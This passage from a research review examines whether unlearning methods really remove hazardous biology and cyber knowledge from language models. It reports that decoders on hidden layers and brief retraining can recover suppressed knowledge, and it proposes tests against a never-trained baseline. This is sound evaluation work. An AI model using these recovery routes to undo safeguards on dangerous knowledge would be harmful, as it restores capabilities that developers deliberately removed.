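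Methods that do change the weights also leave knowledge behind. Reisizadeh and colleagues rewrote the WMDP biology questions as open-ended questions and trained a decoder at each layer of unlearned Zephyr-7B models to produce the answers. They trained the decoders on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. After unlearning with gradient difference and NPO, the models' own outputs contained almost no hazardous content, but the decoders recovered a substantial amount.

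RMU looked better than NPO on the multiple-choice questions, scoring 31.2% to NPO's 42.5%, but its hidden states leaked considerably more in the open-ended test. A decoder trained on most of a subject's questions might learn enough from them to answer some of the rest. Training the same decoder on a model that never learned the material would show how much of the recovery comes from the decoder.

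Finding the responsible components first can make unlearning more selective. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. They patched activations both ways between the paired questions to select the modules that most supported the hazardous answers. They then changed a small fraction of the weights in those modules, avoiding directions that matter for other tasks.

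In Qwen3-8B, Das and Roy's method lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered the score to a similar 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. When they retrained the models on the hazardous subject, their method slowed the recovery, which they describe as "delayed rather than prevented".

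The search keeps the sign of each module's effect but discards the sign when choosing individual weights. It can therefore select weights that oppose the hazardous answer, and the final stage of training could strengthen that opposition. Measuring how much support for that answer the chosen modules lost, and how much opposition they gained, would show whether this happened.

*CLUE* (2025) also locates neurons before unlearning on WMDP. After unlearning, its search linked a larger share of neurons to the forget set. New suppressors could cause this increase, but the shares alone do not show whether the additional neurons support or oppose the answers.

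The best baseline for erased knowledge is a model that never saw the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining on such text, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards after ordinary training. They note that retraining can undo existing safeguards of this latter type within several hundred steps. The gap is strong evidence that safeguards added after training usually leave much of the knowledge in place.

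The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and none of the defenses withstood retraining combined with such prompts.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) reviews research up to mid-2026 and finds no family of methods that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) therefore proposes moving hazardous knowledge into separate subnetworks (experts) that developers can delete. This avoids having to suppress the knowledge, but it works only if nearly all of that knowledge ends up in the deleted experts.

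### From celebrities to dangerous capabilities

There is good evidence that hazardous knowledge can survive unlearning. The evidence that newly formed opposing components are the reason comes from testing 3-billion-parameter models on questions about celebrities and fictional authors. The WMDP studies tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, but did not measure lost support separately from added opposition.

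A fact about a celebrity has one short answer, and the question names the person, whereas a dangerous capability may require many connected facts, a long sequence of steps and the ability to notice mistakes. Much of this knowledge overlaps with ordinary biology, chemistry or programming, so it is unclear exactly what to unlearn. A model might also infer a missing fact from those that remain.

WMDP tests knowledge more relevant to dangerous capabilities than facts about celebrities, but choosing among four options is still much easier than completing a hazardous task. A model could lose enough knowledge to fail the questions and still give useful help with such a task, or it could pass them without being able to do anything dangerous.

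### A sequence of tests

1. **Measure signed attribution before and after unlearning.** Use a logit difference, and report lost support and added opposition separately. Then ablate the neurons with the most added opposition, and compare the result with ablating the same number of random neurons. If only the first ablation brings the answers back, the chosen neurons were suppressing them. If neither does, other components may have compensated.
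2. **Probe the hidden layers with negative controls.** Include questions for which the forgotten answer would be wrong, since an intervention that makes the answer more likely everywhere has not recovered the knowledge. Try a flexible probe as well as a linear one, and repeat the training with shuffled answers to see how much the probe can achieve without real information.
3. **Retrain separate copies on unrelated and related material.** Test only facts that were absent from the retraining data, and record how quickly they return. Recovery after unrelated training is the clearer sign of suppression. For hazardous subjects, evaluators should do this in a secure setting, use proxy questions and keep the retrained copies private.
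4. **Run the same tests on a model that never learned the material.** If the unlearned model recovers the knowledge much faster, or its hidden states reveal more, the unlearning was incomplete. The two models should match in size and other training. When no such model exists, patching can still rank unlearning methods: Lee and colleagues got almost the same order without the reference model, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But the ranking cannot show whether even the best method erased the knowledge.
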